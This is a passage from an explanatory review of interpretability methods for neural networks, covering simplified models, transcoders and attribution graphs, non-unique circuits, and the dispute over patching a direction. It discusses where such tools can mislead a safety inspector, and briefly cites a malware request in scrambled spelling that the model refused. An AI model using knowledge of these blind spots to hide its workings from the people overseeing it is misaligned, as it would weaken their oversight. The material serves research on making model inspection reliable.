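With only four directions, the simplified model's predictions almost exactly matched the original's on new sentences whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When brackets were nested more than ten deep, the original got about 75 per cent right. A version with eight directions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. This version kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that mattered only in the harder cases.

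The third simplification matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original sometimes found the right bracket but also took information from others, which the simplification prevented. A safety inspector who studied the simplified model would have missed some of the original's mistakes.

The team repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predicted the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not fall noticeably on more deeply nested Java. Simplifying a head that helped copy names from earlier in the code had the largest effect. It reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language.

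These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they can't show whether a simplified model does better. Part of the gap may also arise because the original's predictions are less confident in an unfamiliar language, so a disturbance of the same size changes more of them. The bracket results are stronger evidence because the researchers could trace the errors to particular depths.

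### Later evidence on shifted inputs

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, as do transcoders, which also use a dictionary of features but are trained to reproduce what part of a layer does to its input. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the directions in which activations vary. These directions change when the inputs change, for example to another language, but the dictionary still covers the old ones. If a dictionary covered a single direction and new inputs turned the activations 30 degrees away from it, the dictionary would miss a quarter of their squared length.

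Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions without changing which features are active on each input. In tests on several language models, it matched or beat retraining the dictionary on the new data. But they warn that a feature's meaning and effects may change along with its direction, so the old labels need checking. The repair also needs a sample of the new inputs, which is not available for unforeseen situations.

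*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies a mechanism behind a model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model still uses it on inputs from a different distribution. On five tasks, this check helped predict which answers would be correct. It is useful because the model sometimes stops using the mechanism when the distribution changes.

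A simplified account can also mislead by being more accurate than the network it describes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that can perform a task alone. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, its circuits reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for the full network. This means that for at least 17 in every 100 images, the circuits were right and the network was wrong, so the circuits are a poor guide to the network's mistakes, even if they are excellent classifiers.

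### Attribution graphs and their error terms

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced a much larger part of a language model. Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. They trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model.

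The largest replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. *DifFRACT* (2026) similarly replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator. The new images kept the original composition but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

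To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values for that prompt. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly. This match is not evidence for the explanation because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss.

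The result is an attribution graph, a network of arrows from the words of the prompt through active features to the output. Each feature adds up the contributions that reach it and becomes active if the total passes a threshold, so every step is a small additive explanation. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming a sport, and another runs from the player's name to features for basketball. When the researchers suppressed the start of either path, the model became much less likely to answer "basketball", while the other path changed less.

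Two scores measure how much a graph accounts for. Completeness is the share of the important features' inputs that comes from features and words instead of error terms. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. In one representative graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the figures were 0.78 and 0.37. Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable, typically removing nine tenths of its nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour explained. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for two small open models.

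Both scores describe influence within the corrected replacement model, so a high score does not show that the original model works the same way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

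The graphs also work poorly on unusual prompts. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to the request. The graph did show this failure, which a simplified model without error terms would have hidden.

### Interactions hidden by fixed attention

The graph omits some interactions because it holds attention fixed, and its error terms do not show the omission. A head's contribution is the product of how strongly one token attends to another and what information it takes from there. Suppose the attention is 0.9 and the information has a value of 2, for a contribution of 1.8. The graph treats 0.9 as a constant and attributes all 1.8 to the information, so an interaction between two factors appears as a separate effect of one. If a different word elsewhere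 lowered the attention to 0.1, the contribution would fall to 0.2, but the graph has no arrow for that word's effect.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model selected that word because it followed "Aunt". In another example, the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph links the answer to the tokens after "(B)" but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

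The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these, and they chose case studies in which attention was not the main issue. Their experiments on features also held attention fixed, so they could not reveal effects that work by changing attention. The successful examples therefore show that the method can work, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Features and circuits that are not unique

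Even an accurate decomposition may be one of many. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model by moving features from one to another. Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contained, sometimes by combining several of its features.

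Training a dictionary to use few features at once encourages features that stand for combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape can describe a blue square using two of its six features, while a larger dictionary with one feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Both describe the activation equally well, but only the smaller dictionary shows that colour and shape are separate.

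Leask and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the features of other autoencoders. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, since a larger dictionary is not necessarily closer to a set of basic units. Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem. They wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

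A single network can also contain many circuits that compute the same function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, and on average each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways. One reading might be "A or B, but not both" and another "A without B, or B without A". These are different accounts of one fixed network, unlike a Rashomon set, which contains different models.

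They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for units whose values matched the steps. They required that changing a unit have the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Even so, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer matches.

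The number of circuits is partly inflated, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another one. But the problem also appears in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

To choose between candidate circuits, researchers usually score each one by replacing the signals outside it and measuring how far the output probabilities move. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared this score with how often each circuit matched the full model's answer on new prompts. They used circuits from four automatic search methods. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs of equal-sized circuits, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched the full model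 less often.

The score's accuracy also depended on the kind of replacement. On a task about comparing years, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 4 per cent of pairs when signals were replaced with those from other prompts, and in 53 per cent when they were replaced with zeros. But the researchers also used signals from other prompts to decide which circuit was better, so the higher figure arises partly because the two kinds of replacement give different results. Neither kind leaves the network in its normal state.

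### The dispute over patching a direction

Activation patching is a common way to find where a model stores information. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save part of its activation, and insert that part while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted part seems to carry the landmark's location. A finer version replaces the activation along only one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by optimising it until the patch has the desired effect.

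Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can create an illusion. Their simplest example has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal to the output. The table shows what happens when we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

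| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction that mixes the first two units equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the second patch, although the network never uses the last patch's direction to pass on its input. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive but can affect the output.

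They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences with a missing name. For example, Mary and John go shopping, then John hands a drink to someone, and the model should fill in "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that records which name came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

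| What the patch replaces | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot itself affect later layers, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful patch can't show that training put the information there.

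Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, but removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves only 20 per cent of the patch's effect, so this test would classify even that unit as an illusion.

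The 20 per cent figure applies only if we don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1. If we do, the patch keeps its full effect, but so does the patch along the misleading mixture. Without rescaling, the patch along the mixture keeps 40 per cent of its effect. The test therefore cannot identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the objection. In GPT-2 Small, where the MLP passes on 768 numbers instead of one, the test distinguished the two directions.

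Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to count as a finding, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. That is a good reason not to publish the direction as an explanation, but the patch did have a real effect. It reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7 per cent, which would lower a typical preference for the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so patching along it may only produce one particular answer.

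Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues on most of the evidence. When they repeated the name experiment, patching the residual stream changed the answer in about 70 per cent of cases, while patching the MLP changed it in 4 per cent. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. Makelov and colleagues establish that a patch can control an output through a route the model does not normally use, and Wu and colleagues establish that a direction is not false just because part of it is disconnected. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute settled once researchers state their goals. Someone who only wants to change the output can use either kind of direction, but someone who claims to have found where the model stores a fact needs more evidence than a successful patch.

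### Tests that a convenient account would fail

Changing several parts at once can expose errors that single changes miss, for instance when either of two features alone can produce the answer. The test is stricter if researchers predict the size of each effect beforehand, use prompts that were not used to build the account, and let attention change in response. Ameisen and colleagues often changed groups of features together, but they usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Choosing the layer in advance would prevent them from selecting the most favorable result.

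Shifted inputs are most useful where rival accounts make different predictions. Unfamiliar bracket patterns immediately distinguished the four-direction model from the original, which more sentences with familiar patterns would not have done. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes more generally that two mechanisms with the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful, even if their parts do not correspond. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a variable found by a trained search may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it, and that more powerful search tools make this more likely.

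A random baseline shows how much of a result the search could have produced by itself. Makelov and colleagues' random MLP is one example, and the random mixtures of autoencoder features described earlier are another. For a circuit, researchers can compare its score with the scores of random circuits of the same size. If the random circuits do nearly as well, researchers can learn little from the score about the parts they selected.

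Finally, researchers should report what the account leaves out. The additivity residual measures this for a sum of effects, and the error terms measure it for an attribution graph. Researchers should also report how closely the replacement model matches the original network without the error terms, because with them the match is always perfect. They should break down both figures by type of input, since a good average can include prompts like the scrambled malware request, for which the graph explained almost nothing.
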